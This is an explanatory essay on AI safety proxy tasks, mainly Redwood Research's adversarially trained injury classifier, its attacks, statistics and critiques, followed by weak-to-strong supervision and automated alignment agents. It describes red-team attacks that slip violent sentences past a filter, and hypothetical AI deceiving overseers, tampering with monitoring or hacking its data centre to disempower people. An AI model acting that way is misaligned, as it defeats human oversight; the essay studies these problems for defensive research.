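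Redwood tested the four classifiers on 100,033 new sentences, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury (95% interval) | Harmless sentences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.003% (0 to 0.007%) | 25.5% |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 0.005% (0 to 0.010%) | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.003% (0 to 0.008%) | 27.8% |
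| With tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 0.002% (0 to 0.006%) | 24.5% |

The failure rates in the third column are weighted. A prompt in the middle of a sword fight may need 20 attempts before the classifier accepts a sentence, which gives the classifier 20 chances to make a mistake. The test set had only one sentence per prompt, so such prompts are under-represented among the accepted sentences. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight w = 1/a, where a is the share of 100 further completions of the same prompt that the classifier accepts. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of accepted sentences with an injury, divided by the total weight of all accepted sentences. They warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because a few heavily weighted misses would raise the rate a lot, and a test of this size could easily contain none.

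Filtering with the baseline classifier cut the share of sentences describing injuries from about 2.4 per cent to about 0.003 per cent, a factor of 800, before Redwood had done any adversarial training. Much of this reduction came from the strict threshold.

Adversarial training did not measurably lower the rate any further, but the test could hardly have shown an improvement. A classifier that misses two injuries per test on average will miss none about 14 per cent of the time by luck, so even a perfect score from the final classifier would not have been clear evidence of improvement. The researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where misses are more common, and again saw no meaningful difference. That is better evidence that the training did little to improve performance on ordinary stories. It also did no harm, although replacing more than a tenth of the training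 data with attacks could have made the classifier worse.

Together, the four classifiers missed four different sentences, and Redwood's researchers judged only one of them clearly injurious. That sentence mentions in passing that someone called Alex has died. Another was "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could describe someone who was drunk. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the test had no "Unsure" option, so labellers had to label unclear sentences as injurious or not.

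### What adversarial training added

Redwood did find an effect when people deliberately attacked the classifiers. With the tools, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline and 26 minutes in the final classifier. Without the tools, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that the training had not fixed.

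The successful attacks also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled. The worst attack on the baseline was about someone losing their only remaining hand. The worst on the final classifier showed a dead woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too. Ten examples per classifier and one rater are weak evidence, but the trend is consistent with the longer search times.

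Redwood at first overestimated how much the tools helped. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tools and only one in three and a half hours without them. That tenfold difference rested on a single success. When Ziegler and colleagues compared the two methods properly, the tools sped up attacks by a factor of about 1.5 against the baseline classifier and 1.7 against the final one. Redwood later described this as making contractors twice as fast.

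Readers outside Redwood questioned how much the doubling in search time mattered. Some had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, so that an unaided person could not find one. An attacker who needs 44 minutes instead of 20 to find a failure can still find several in a day.

### A blatant failure after 40 minutes

Redwood announced its results in May 2022 in a fairly positive tone. In August, Ziegler told Filan that they were "a little bit disappointing". The following month Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), gave a much franker account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, saying that the first announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted the misleading impression. Redwood also added a note to the original post.

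In the first of two further experiments in the new account, a Redwood researcher used the tools to attack the classifier with an unambiguous injury. The prompt was a quiet scene about a garden. The completion began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and went on to a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. The researcher took about 40 minutes to find this example.

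The contractors had rarely produced anything like this because Redwood had told them to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the sentence. The easiest way to do that was to hint at the injury. In a typical example, a character remarks that someone "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies that a throat was cut the day before. The classifier therefore trained on thousands of hints and very few explicit descriptions of violent death written in strange prose.

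In the second experiment, Redwood Research checked whether the classifier had learned its adversarial examples at all. At an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, the classifier marked more than 99 per cent of held-out tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although people had labelled most attacks of this kind as injurious. At the strict threshold, it caught nearly all of them. Both results are possible because a sentence that scores 3 per cent passes the ordinary threshold but fails the strict one. According to Redwood, such a small model could not learn much from about 6,000 examples.

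Redwood also came to doubt its main positive result, suspecting that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier recognising signs of the attacks. Text edited word by word to lower a score tends to read oddly, and a classifier that learns to flag odd text will take longer to fool even if it gets no better at recognising injuries. This would also explain why performance on ordinary stories did not improve. However, attacks made without the tools also took longer to find, by about the same factor, so odd word replacements can't be the whole explanation. The classifier may also have learned to recognise particular contractors' tactics, since many of them found a simple one and reused it.

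More frequent retraining could have tested the suspicion. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted attacks. If Redwood had retrained it after every small batch, the familiar tactics would have stopped working, and contractors would have had to write attacks that looked increasingly like ordinary stories. If the classifier had still become harder to fool, that would have meant it was learning about injuries.

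### How many labels would ten nines need?

Even if the training had worked perfectly, Redwood could not have shown that it had reached the reliability Christiano hoped for. Suppose a filter fails on a share p of its outputs, and people check n of them at random and find no failures. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

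(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when a test of n sentences has no failures. With no failures in 100,033 sentences, the bound would have been about 0.003 per cent, or between four and five nines of reliability. With two failures, it rises to about 6.3/n, or 0.006 per cent. Surge AI described the goal as 99.999 per cent reliability, which would take 300,000 labels without a failure to show. Ten nines means a failure rate of one in ten billion, and showing it would take some 30 billion labels, about 300,000 times the size of Redwood's test set. Thirty nines, the top of Christiano's range, would take 3 × 10³⁰ labels.

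Labels are also not reliable enough to measure a failure rate of one in ten billion. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 test sentences, about one in 256. A third person settled each disagreement, but labelling errors would still far outnumber real failures at that rate. The rule of three also applies only if the test outputs come from the same distribution as the deployed system's, so it gives no bound for new kinds of story or for a generator trying to get past the filter.

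Deliberate search finds failures much faster than random sampling. At the baseline's estimated rate, someone labeling random filtered sentences has to check about 33,000 per failure, while a contractor with the tools needed 13 minutes. But a search doesn't measure how often failures happen, and one that finds nothing may have been too weak.

Redwood Research had noticed a related difficulty in 2021. Any method that picks out sentences the classifier is likely to get wrong could also run as part of the filter. If a second model can spot some of the first one's mistakes, developers can use both, and finding the mistakes that both miss takes a new idea or more human labels. Labelling the sentences that only just pass always helps. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a sentence it rates 99.1 per cent safe is nine times as likely to be a failure as one it rates 99.9 per cent safe.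 But this gain is far too small to make collecting 30 billion labels feasible.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future work try statistical methods designed for very rare events, or proofs of an upper bound on the failure rate. Until an approach like these works on fuzzy, human-judged failures, researchers can use a target of ten nines to choose methods, but nobody can verify that a system has met it.

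### Why the failure is hard to interpret

Redwood fell well short of its aim, but it did not think it had demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in its training process could explain what happened. The results are compatible with three explanations. Adversarial training might be unable to produce very high reliability, the injury task might be hard for reasons unrelated to controlling powerful AI, or Redwood might have carried out a good plan badly. A researcher who believed the first explanation would drop the method, one who believed the second would change the task, and one who believed the third would try again.

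Plenty of evidence points to poor execution. Redwood rewarded borderline attacks, retrained too rarely, used a generator skewed toward Alex Rider, and lost the "Unsure" label from its test. It could have fixed each of these problems without changing the method or the basic task.

The task itself also caused trouble, because Redwood Research's definition of injury covered any hint that someone had once died, and the classifier had to recognize thousands of indirect ways of saying so. Many of its failures probably came from limited capability. Redwood concluded that reducing these failures with a larger model would have taught it little about alignment, and that it should have chosen a catastrophe that only a competent system could cause.

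Critics outside Redwood put more weight on the method. They found the outcome unsurprising, since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend classifiers against attack, and the best image classifiers still withstood fewer than half of attacks that made barely visible changes. Redwood had let attackers write anything, which is harder to defend against. The critics did not object to the choice of problem, but they thought a more thorough look at the literature and advice from specialists would have shown the team that it needed a new idea, or at least led it to change its approach sooner.

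This criticism is strong but not decisive. Image researchers mostly sought high accuracy on every picture, while Redwood let its filter reject a quarter of harmless sentences, and nobody knew how much that would help. It helped a great deal on ordinary stories and much less against determined attackers. The earlier failures should have made Redwood less confident of success, but Redwood could not have learned from them how far a cautious filter would get on an easy task.

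Success would have been much easier to learn from. If the classifier had been robust, Redwood could have removed one part of its training at a time to see which parts mattered, but doing this shows very little when the classifier was never robust. Ambitious proxy projects are often harder to learn from when they fail, which is a reason to begin with tasks where partial success is likely.

Redwood took the failure as evidence that robustness on a challenging task doesn't come easily to a team that makes many mistakes, and as weak evidence about what a better-run project on an easier task could do. That seems fair, but anyone can defend any method this way, since every failed project has flaws that might explain its failure. Researchers can guard against this by saying in advance what result would count against the method, or by repeating the experiment with one thing changed. Redwood next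 ran experiments on simpler tasks that a program could check, partly to test whether training on weak attacks protects a model against strong ones.

### Later attempts

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole experiment, with fresh human attacks and retraining, on a larger or newer model. In a comment under dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported trying the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3. The model failed when he asked directly whether the text contained an injury, but did much better when he had it go through the text step by step. This suggests better comprehension would remove some failures. It doesn't show that GPT-3 was more robust, because the attacker wrote that sentence to fool Redwood's classifier, and someone who attacked GPT-3 with the same tools might have found other sentences that fooled it.

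The closest later experiment, reported by Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the same type of classifier and Redwood's own data. They noted that Redwood's adversarially trained classifiers had remained somewhat vulnerable to the kind of attack used in training, and they tried a method that needs no written attacks. During training, a program makes small changes to the numbers inside the network, chosen to increase its errors as much as possible, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. The idea is that a failure hard to trigger with text may be easier to trigger from inside the network.

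Casper and colleagues compared the new method with a more conventional version that changes only the numbers representing the input words. They tested both on attacks that Redwood's contractors had written, and scored each by the tradeoffs it offered between accuracy on ordinary text and robustness to attack. The new method improved on the conventional one by only 1.1 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on image classification, so a large advantage on one proxy task almost disappeared on another. Because the text experiment reused a fixed set of old attacks, it can't show how long a person would need to find a new failure.

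AI companies have since automated much of the attacking. OpenAI found that human attackers could not supply the volume and variety of examples needed for training, and it now trains models, including one called GPT-Red, to generate attacks while other models are training. Redwood had tried to fine-tune a language model as an attacker and failed. Ziegler doubted that such an attacker could reliably beat a classifier built from the same base model, because both would start with roughly the same knowledge. But when Filan pressed him, he agreed that it could still help find the cases that people most need to label.

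## Deciding which part of a proxy task matters

The core of a proxy task is the part whose solution would help researchers understand the target problem. Researchers can also spend months on failures that come only from details of the task or the limits of the models in use, and learn nothing about future systems. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's 2021 announcement of the injury project, found it "kind of conceptually confusing" to decide what the core was. The analogy with powerful systems had convinced him that the task was worth doing, but it didn't settle which of the classifier's mistakes mattered or which stories Redwood should measure them on.

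### Which failures count

In one fan fiction prompt, two priests are fighting a pair of attackers. One attacker is hidden in the shadows, so the priests aim their deadly spells at the other, Fil. The generator continued: "A few did. And they were successful." This doesn't make much sense, but the simplest reading is that the spells hit Fil. Some of Redwood's classifiers classified the continuation as harmless.

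Shlegeris decided not to count this as a serious failure because he suspected that the models had not understood the sentence. To check, he gave the prompt and completion to several generative models and had them continue the story. Redwood's own generator and Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, wrote as though nothing bad had happened to Fil. Da Vinci, the largest version, got it right. He contrasted this with the story in which the narrator shoots at a man and the next sentence is "It had the effect that you'd expect". The generator's continuation of that story implied that someone had been hurt, so the classifier had let through an injury that the generator understood.

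Redwood drew the line here because it wanted to reduce the risk of an AI intentionally doing something bad. A system can't intend a harm it doesn't recognise, so a harm that no model in the experiment recognised seems to belong to a different problem.

But the continuation test lacks a threshold. A generative model writes something different each time, and Shlegeris did not know how many continuations had to imply an injury for him to say that the model understood. Suppose Fil is hurt or dead in 30 continuations out of 100. If the threshold is 20, the classifier has made a mistake that Redwood must fix, but if it is 50, Redwood can ignore the mistake. The analogy with powerful AI gives no reason to prefer either number, and a team that sets the threshold after seeing the results can make its classifier look better or worse than it is.

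The test is also indirect, because it examines the generator, and the classifier is a separate model that may understand more or less. A continuation that moves on to another character gives no evidence either way. Most seriously for the target problem, the test assumes that the model's writing reflects what it understands. A deceptively aligned model could understand what had happened to Fil and still write a next sentence in which Fil is fine, and researchers would excuse the failure as an honest mistake.

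Shlegeris also saw a good argument for the opposite decision. A safe classifier should perhaps reject whatever it does not understand, so that the whole system does only things that are obviously safe. On this view, the classifier did fail in the Fil case, because it passed a sentence it did not understand, whether or not anyone got hurt. To fix that, researchers would need a reliable way to get a classifier to reveal when it doesn't understand something, and Shlegeris thought a version of the project devoted to this might be interesting too.

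A strict blocking threshold partly achieves this, but only if the classifier gives higher scores to sentences that confuse it. The sentence about exploding eyes that later got past Redwood's final classifier ended in a jumble of unrelated words, and the classifier still rated it 99.9 per cent safe. Rejecting everything confusing would also block many harmless sentences, because fan fiction is full of confusing sentences in which nobody is hurt. Still, this version of the task has a clear advantage over Shlegeris's, because researchers can score it without first settling what a model understood. The filter should block the Fil sentence whether or not the model understood it.

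### Which inputs count

Redwood also had to choose prompts for measuring whether filtering made the stories worse. Shlegeris found that less than 1 per cent of random excerpts from fan fiction, the obvious choice, were at all likely to lead to an injury, because very little fiction consists of fight scenes.

That makes the quality score nearly useless as a measure of what filtering does to a fight scene. Let p be the share of prompts that invite an injury, and let q be the filtered generator's score on those prompts, meaning how often people prefer its sentence to an unfiltered one. Suppose filtering does no damage on the other prompts, so the score there is the neutral 50 per cent. The overall score is then

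S = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × q.

If p = 0.01 and the filter ruins every fight scene, so that it loses every comparison there and q = 0, the overall score is still 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Someone who saw only this number would conclude that filtering did almost no harm.

Ziegler and colleagues compared sentences on 5,000 prompts for each classifier, which gave a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, more than the half-point a filter could lose by ruining every fight scene. Their rule for choosing a blocking threshold required only that the lower end of the 95 per cent interval stay above 48 per cent. In their large test on unselected prompts, 2.4 per cent of the sentences involved an injury under Redwood's broad definition. If the same share of prompts invited an injury, a filter that lost every comparison on them would still score 48.8 per cent. The lower end of its interval would be about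 48.1 per cent, so it would pass.

Most comparisons on random excerpts are uninformative for a second reason, which Shlegeris noticed when he tried to save on labelling. Often the unfiltered generator's first sentence is one that the classifier would have accepted anyway. In those cases the filtered and unfiltered sentences are both random draws from the accepted ones, and they could just as easily have been the other way round, so the expected score is exactly 50 per cent. The filter can gain or lose quality only where it rejects the unfiltered sentence. Redwood's final classifier rejected about a quarter of random sentences and scored 49.4 per cent overall. If w is the score where it made a difference, then

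0.494 = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × w,

which gives w ≈ 0.476. So where the filter changed something, people preferred its sentence about 47.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of nearly three points. That is still a small loss, and it is better evidence than the overall score that a cautious filter does little harm to ordinary stories. It doesn't separate the fight scenes from the many harmless sentences that the filter also rejected.

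Redwood could instead have used only prompts where the original author went on to write an injury. This would have made the problem much harder. If a villain has just fired at close range, the bullet can miss, but stories where every bullet misses will seem strained, so even a perfect filter may score well below 50 per cent. A low score would then partly reflect how much the story needed an injury.

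The choice of prompts depends on what researchers expect of future AI. Random excerpts suit researchers who expect powerful systems to be near a catastrophe only rarely, and who want to learn how to make them never cause one when avoiding it is usually easy. If they instead expect useful work and danger to occur together, as they might for an AI that researches pathogens, injury-laden prompts are a better fit. Christiano's case for the project fits the random excerpts, because he argues that a system can be cautious without losing much performance when most inputs are obviously safe. But researchers can't use the quality score on random excerpts to estimate how much safety would reduce performance in the dangerous minority of cases. They could report quality scores separately for the two kinds of prompt, which would at least show readers which question the experiment had answered.

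### Which improvements count

As Redwood looked for efficient ways to find its classifier's mistakes, Shlegeris kept encountering the objection that any such method could also run inside the filter. He called this a kind of "no-free-lunch theorem".

One method of finding the classifier's mistakes was to look at prompts on which the generator nearly always writes an injury, but the filter could counter this by counting its own rejections and becoming stricter with each one. The method relies on the fact that if the classifier rejects 99 sentences in a row and accepts the hundredth, the hundredth is unusually likely to be a mistake. To illustrate how strong this effect can be with invented numbers, suppose a classifier misses one injury in a thousand and accepts 75 per cent of harmless sentences. After a quiet prompt, where 1 per cent of the generator's sentences involve an injury, about one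 accepted sentence in 74,000 involves an injury. After a prompt in the middle of a battle, where 90 per cent do, the share is about one in 84. A researcher who collects accepted sentences from battles will therefore find mistakes almost 900 times as fast.

If this method finds a hundred new mistakes, the fair comparison is with a filter that already uses it. Likewise, if a second model catches some of the first one's errors, the fair comparison is with a filter that uses both models. If running both takes too much computation, developers can train one model to imitate the pair (distillation). Shlegeris thought that if only distillation remained, the core of the problem was probably solved. The core consists of the mistakes that no model or rule available to the developers can identify.

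New information from people avoids the objection. Ziegler told Filan that Redwood had asked its labellers to judge sentences on which several classifiers disagreed. These sentences taught the classifier more per label than random ones did, but the improvement was too small for Redwood to include in its paper. Filan suggested that understanding a network's workings might also help, for example if somebody noticed that a certain pattern of activity in one layer comes before dangerous mistakes. Ziegler was cautious, because ordinary training already adjusts every part of the network and might exploit the same pattern. He thought researchers had a better chance if they could compare the model's whole computation with an understanding of what the task requires, since ordinary training learns only from individual examples.

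Shlegeris accepted that more efficient ways to find known kinds of mistake were still helpful and important. A method that finds mistakes may be too slow to run on every output, and developers may need it most during training. His point was that a more efficient method is weak evidence of progress on mistakes that nobody can yet find.

### Catastrophes that take competence

After the results came in, Ziegler's team at Redwood Research changed its mind about the task. In a September 2022 account, it classed the filter's mistakes as failures of capability, not intent. It wanted future tasks to involve "competent catastrophes", which a model can cause only because it is capable. Its example was an AI that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds the operators false data, so that everything seems fine while it takes further steps to disempower people.

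No system does that by accident. Redwood also argued that a system able to do it should easily be able to refrain, given the right incentives, and called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment. The argument shows that the system would be able to behave well, but not that training would give it the right incentives. In a deceptively aligned model, training has failed to do so.

Redwood proposed two changes that would have brought the injury task closer to this standard. The first was to count only injuries that the completion describes vividly. The second was to test a generator trained to avoid injuries, instead of the filter tested in the 2022 experiment.

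The second change matters because a weak filter fails often, while a weak generator almost never does. The filter has to interpret sentences somebody else wrote, whereas the generator can't describe a stabbing vividly except by luck. As the generator improves, it becomes able to write such a scene and has to learn not to. Its failures then show that it has learned something about how people describe injuries. Redwood hoped that such a model could also learn to avoid describing them, but said it remained to be seen whether this would happen in practice.

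Redwood had earlier dropped its plan to train the generator because doing so would save little computation. By May 2022 it thought that ordinary training could make a generator 99.9 per cent reliable, and that a classifier built into the same network could catch the remaining failures for about 0.1 per cent more computation. This is a good reason to skip training the generator if the only benefit is to save computation. But filtering out bad outputs is a different task from not producing them, and only a generator that learns not to produce them resembles a powerful system that refrains from causing a catastrophe it could cause.

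Ziegler also regretted that Redwood used one broad definition of injury for both training and testing. The broad definition worked well in training because it made the classifier cautious, but it meant that the classifier could fail in testing on a sentence whose meaning people disputed. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had defined the true catastrophe narrowly and used a broader definition for training. The gap between the two definitions would provide a safety margin, because a model that misjudged a case at the edge of the broader one would still not have caused a catastrophe.

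Developers of a future system could do the same. They might count only tampering with the system's monitoring as a catastrophe, but train the system to stay away from monitoring software altogether. If it then opened a monitoring log, they would have a warning and could correct it before it did any harm.

A narrower definition would also have changed how Redwood's contractors attacked. If only vivid injuries had counted, they could not have succeeded with hints and would have had to look for sentences like the one about exploding eyes. But a team can narrow a definition after the fact until its failures disappear, so Redwood would have had to settle the definition before the attacks began.

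These changes would not have satisfied Ziegler. He conceded that even a narrow definition of injury doesn't require a model to act deliberately or coherently. A generator may write a vivid stabbing only because its training stories contain stabbings. In the data-centre example, by contrast, the AI has to take many steps toward one goal.

### Would a larger model remove the failure?

Redwood's view was that larger models would have improved its results without teaching it much about alignment. Researchers can apply this reasoning to any failure on a proxy task by asking whether a larger model would fix it if nothing else changed. If so, alignment researchers add little by working on it, since AI companies are building more capable models anyway. Fixing a failure that would persist probably requires changing the training method or the system's design, and what researchers learn from that might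 carry over to the future control problem.

Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog essay about the project, makes a similar distinction. An AI that runs a business might know that it must not commit murder but not know that arsenic in food kills people. The essay calls this kind of problem self-resolving, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous would probably know about arsenic. Another AI might know that children are human but have learned a rule against killing that covers only adults, because its training examples never involved children. Greater intelligence doesn't fix this second problem, because the AI has learned the wrong rule.

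The failure on the Fil sentence is the kind that resolves itself as models get larger. Two small models misread the sentence, and a larger one from the same family as Curie read it correctly, with no new method and no training on injuries. This is good evidence that size was the main obstacle, though it isn't quite a test of a larger classifier. Astral Codex Ten explains the failure on the story about Jackie and the crate the same way, saying the model was too stupid to see what followed when the timer ran out.

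The classifier's failure on the exploding-eyes sentence is harder to diagnose. The sentence states outright that a man died, so there is little to infer. Redwood's researchers made several similar attacks, which open with gentle romance, turn extremely violent for a moment, and then switch to an unrelated genre, such as advertising spam. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the classifier had so many other ways to categorise the passage that it missed the violence. That looks more like a failure to apply knowledge of what an exploding eye means than a lack of that knowledge.

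Quintin Pope's trial of the sentence on GPT-3 doesn't settle the matter. GPT-3 got it wrong when asked directly and right when it worked step by step, so the model's size can't explain the difference. Replying to Pope under Redwood Research's post, Redwood's Nate Thomas objected that what mattered was how easily someone could find a failure in the new model by attacking it with the same tools.

Thomas's objection means that the larger-model question has to be applied differently when failures come from an attacker. For a natural mistake like the Fil sentence, researchers can show the old example to a larger model and see whether it makes the same mistake. For an attack, they have to train the larger classifier in the same way, let people attack it afresh, and compare how long the attacks take and how severe the failures are. If fresh attacks on a much larger classifier still turned up plain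 descriptions of violent death within an hour, the failure would belong to the core. Pope thought this test would be difficult to run in practice on a model that reasons before it answers, because Redwood's tools relied on a continuous score that changed slightly with each word, while such a model answers only yes or no. He suggested asking the model many times and blocking the sentence if enough of the answers were yes.

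Ziegler and colleagues touched on a weakness in this question. They expected larger models to do substantially better, but thought researchers would be in qualitatively the same situation, because the best models of 2022 still failed to understand many things that people do. Models have improved enormously since then, but they also do harder work, and a system that designs proteins or runs a company's network will meet situations it only partly understands. A larger model avoids the Fil mistake but makes others on harder material. If that continues, the ability to notice one's own confusion, which Shlegeris considered as a rival core for the project, will remain useful however large models become.

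### What a narrower task leaves out

By concentrating on competent catastrophes, researchers give up on accidents, and accidents can be catastrophic too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to describe the difference. It splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". According to the paper, failures dominated by bias should look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and those dominated by variance should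 look like industrial accidents.

If capable systems on complex tasks fail mostly by behaving inconsistently, a research programme that studies only the competent pursuit of wrong goals will miss much of the danger. An AI that operates a chemical plant could release a toxic cloud because it handled the same alarm differently on two days, even if it shared its designers' goals. But consistent errors can be honest mistakes too. A classifier that misread the Fil sentence the same way every time would show pure bias without any bad intentions. So researchers can't measure variance and treat the rest of the error as evidence of misalignment.

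Shlegeris has since criticised the injury task on other grounds. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he and Greenblatt compare it with the classifiers that Anthropic later trained to block dangerous requests, and he says Redwood used "kind of a dumb and fake definition of failure instead of a real definition". With a real definition, it is mostly clear which failures count. If a classifier lets through a weapons request because it wasn't capable enough at chemistry to recognise it, the user still gets the instructions, so the developers have to fix the mistake even if all it takes is a larger model. A team working on such a task can do something useful before it finds the core, but it needs to find the core before it claims to have learned something about more powerful systems.

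Redwood itself had gone the other way in 2022, toward tasks that were more artificial but much quicker. When a reader asked why it wasn't repeating the injury experiment with its mistakes corrected, Ziegler replied under Redwood Research's post that changing the definition and training the generator would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster in simpler settings. One task he suggested was classifying strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if every closing bracket has its own earlier opening bracket and no opening bracket is left over. A short program can check this instantly, so a team can attack a model, label the results and retrain it without waiting for contractors. This lets the team test one thing at a time, such as how often to retrain the model, or whether a few varied batches of attacks work as well as many small ones.

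The bracket task has none of the injury task's ambiguous cases, such as harm to vampires or sentences that might imply a death. This makes the work fast, but it also removes the human judgement that Ziegler had wanted in the injury task. The bracket task also does badly on the larger-model question, because a small model may fail simply by losing count in a long string, which is the kind of honest mistake Redwood had decided to avoid. The task is useful for showing how attacks and retraining interact, but a team would still have to test whether the same pattern held for a catastrophe that only people can recognise. Redwood stopped working on these simpler tasks before it got that far, after several months of slower progress than it wanted.

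## Testing whether success on a proxy task carries over

To find out whether a lesson from one task holds elsewhere, a team has to try what worked in a changed setting and measure again. Researchers usually begin with new data of the same kind. They may then try a different task or a larger model, and in a few cases a production system (a model that a company trains for its customers).

A method carries over if researchers can apply it to another model or dataset and get a similar gain, while behaviour carries over if a trained model also behaves well in situations unlike its training. The developers of a dangerous system would need both. Their method would have to work on a more capable model than any they had tried it on, and that model's good behaviour would have to extend from the safe inputs it was trained on to dangerous ones.

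### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to train AI systems on work they can't judge reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code. Weak-to-strong supervision is a proxy task for this problem, in which a small language model stands in for the people and a large one for the future system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

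The researchers train the small model on correct answers to a task and have it label new examples, many of them incorrectly. They then train the large model on those labels. The large model should already know a lot about the task from its original training, so the labels may only need to show it what people want. In the worst case, it learns to copy the small model's mistakes. The researchers also train a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it can do with perfect supervision.

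The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the small model, and the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels. The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student gets 75 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

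A student can have a high PGR and still be unreliable. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 gets one question in five wrong. PGR is also unstable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the teacher scores 78 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the teacher was not much smaller, and almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would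 prefer, which is the task most like the way companies train their assistants.

Improvements to the training method didn't carry over well between tasks either, and none worked on every task. One method rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident predictions when the teacher disagreed. This helped a great deal on the language tasks, raising the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student. Another method used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This helped on chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference task.

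The method transferred better to a larger model. Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, so the result of nearly 0.8 with GPT-4 as the student fairly tests whether the method works on a model it was not designed around.

The paper lists two ways its experiments differ from the target problem. The first, which it calls "imitation saliency", is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so a model that people supervise may learn to give the answer they would give, mistakes included. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a small language model. In the experiments, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, but this may not hold for superhuman models with human teachers.

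The other disanalogy is "pretraining leakage". The large models had learned from human-written text that probably included good answers to similar questions. A system with superhuman knowledge may have acquired much of it without seeing any superhuman answers, and such knowledge may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues made a small start on this problem by using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach a model that had learned from unlabeled images. The student still did much better than its teacher.

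Both differences probably make the proxy task easier than the target problem, so the results may be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues suggested checking how much this matters by having schoolchildren supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results are similar with human supervisors.

### Nine agents and one score

PGR is a single number that a program can calculate, which makes weak-to-strong supervision suitable for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion.

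The researchers prepared three tasks with yes-or-no labels. In the chat task, the student had to decide which of two replies people preferred. In the mathematics and code tasks, it had to decide whether a solution was correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. In the code task, for example, the student trained on easy and medium problems, and the second test set contained harder ones.

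Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000. The agents could run any experiments they liked and shared their results on a forum. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, because agents without one soon converged on the same few ideas and made less progress.

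One simple method trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps, and reached 0.68. Another method, which the researchers call "EM posterior", reached 0.78 by correcting the teacher's labels. The untrained student first judges which reply is better, with the question put in several wordings and the replies in both orders. The method then uses the pattern of agreement between student and teacher to estimate how far to trust each of the teacher's labels, and combines the two judgments into a new label. The student trains on the new labels, and its improved predictions then help to correct the labels again.

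The score of 0.97 comes from test data the agents had not trained on, but they could submit predictions for it as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. When a method is chosen because it scored best out of many attempts, its score is partly due to luck. Transfer to mathematics and code was therefore a better test. The researchers took two leading methods from the chat task and allowed themselves to adjust only the numerical settings.

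The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The code result was about half the chat result, but still twice as good as that of the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

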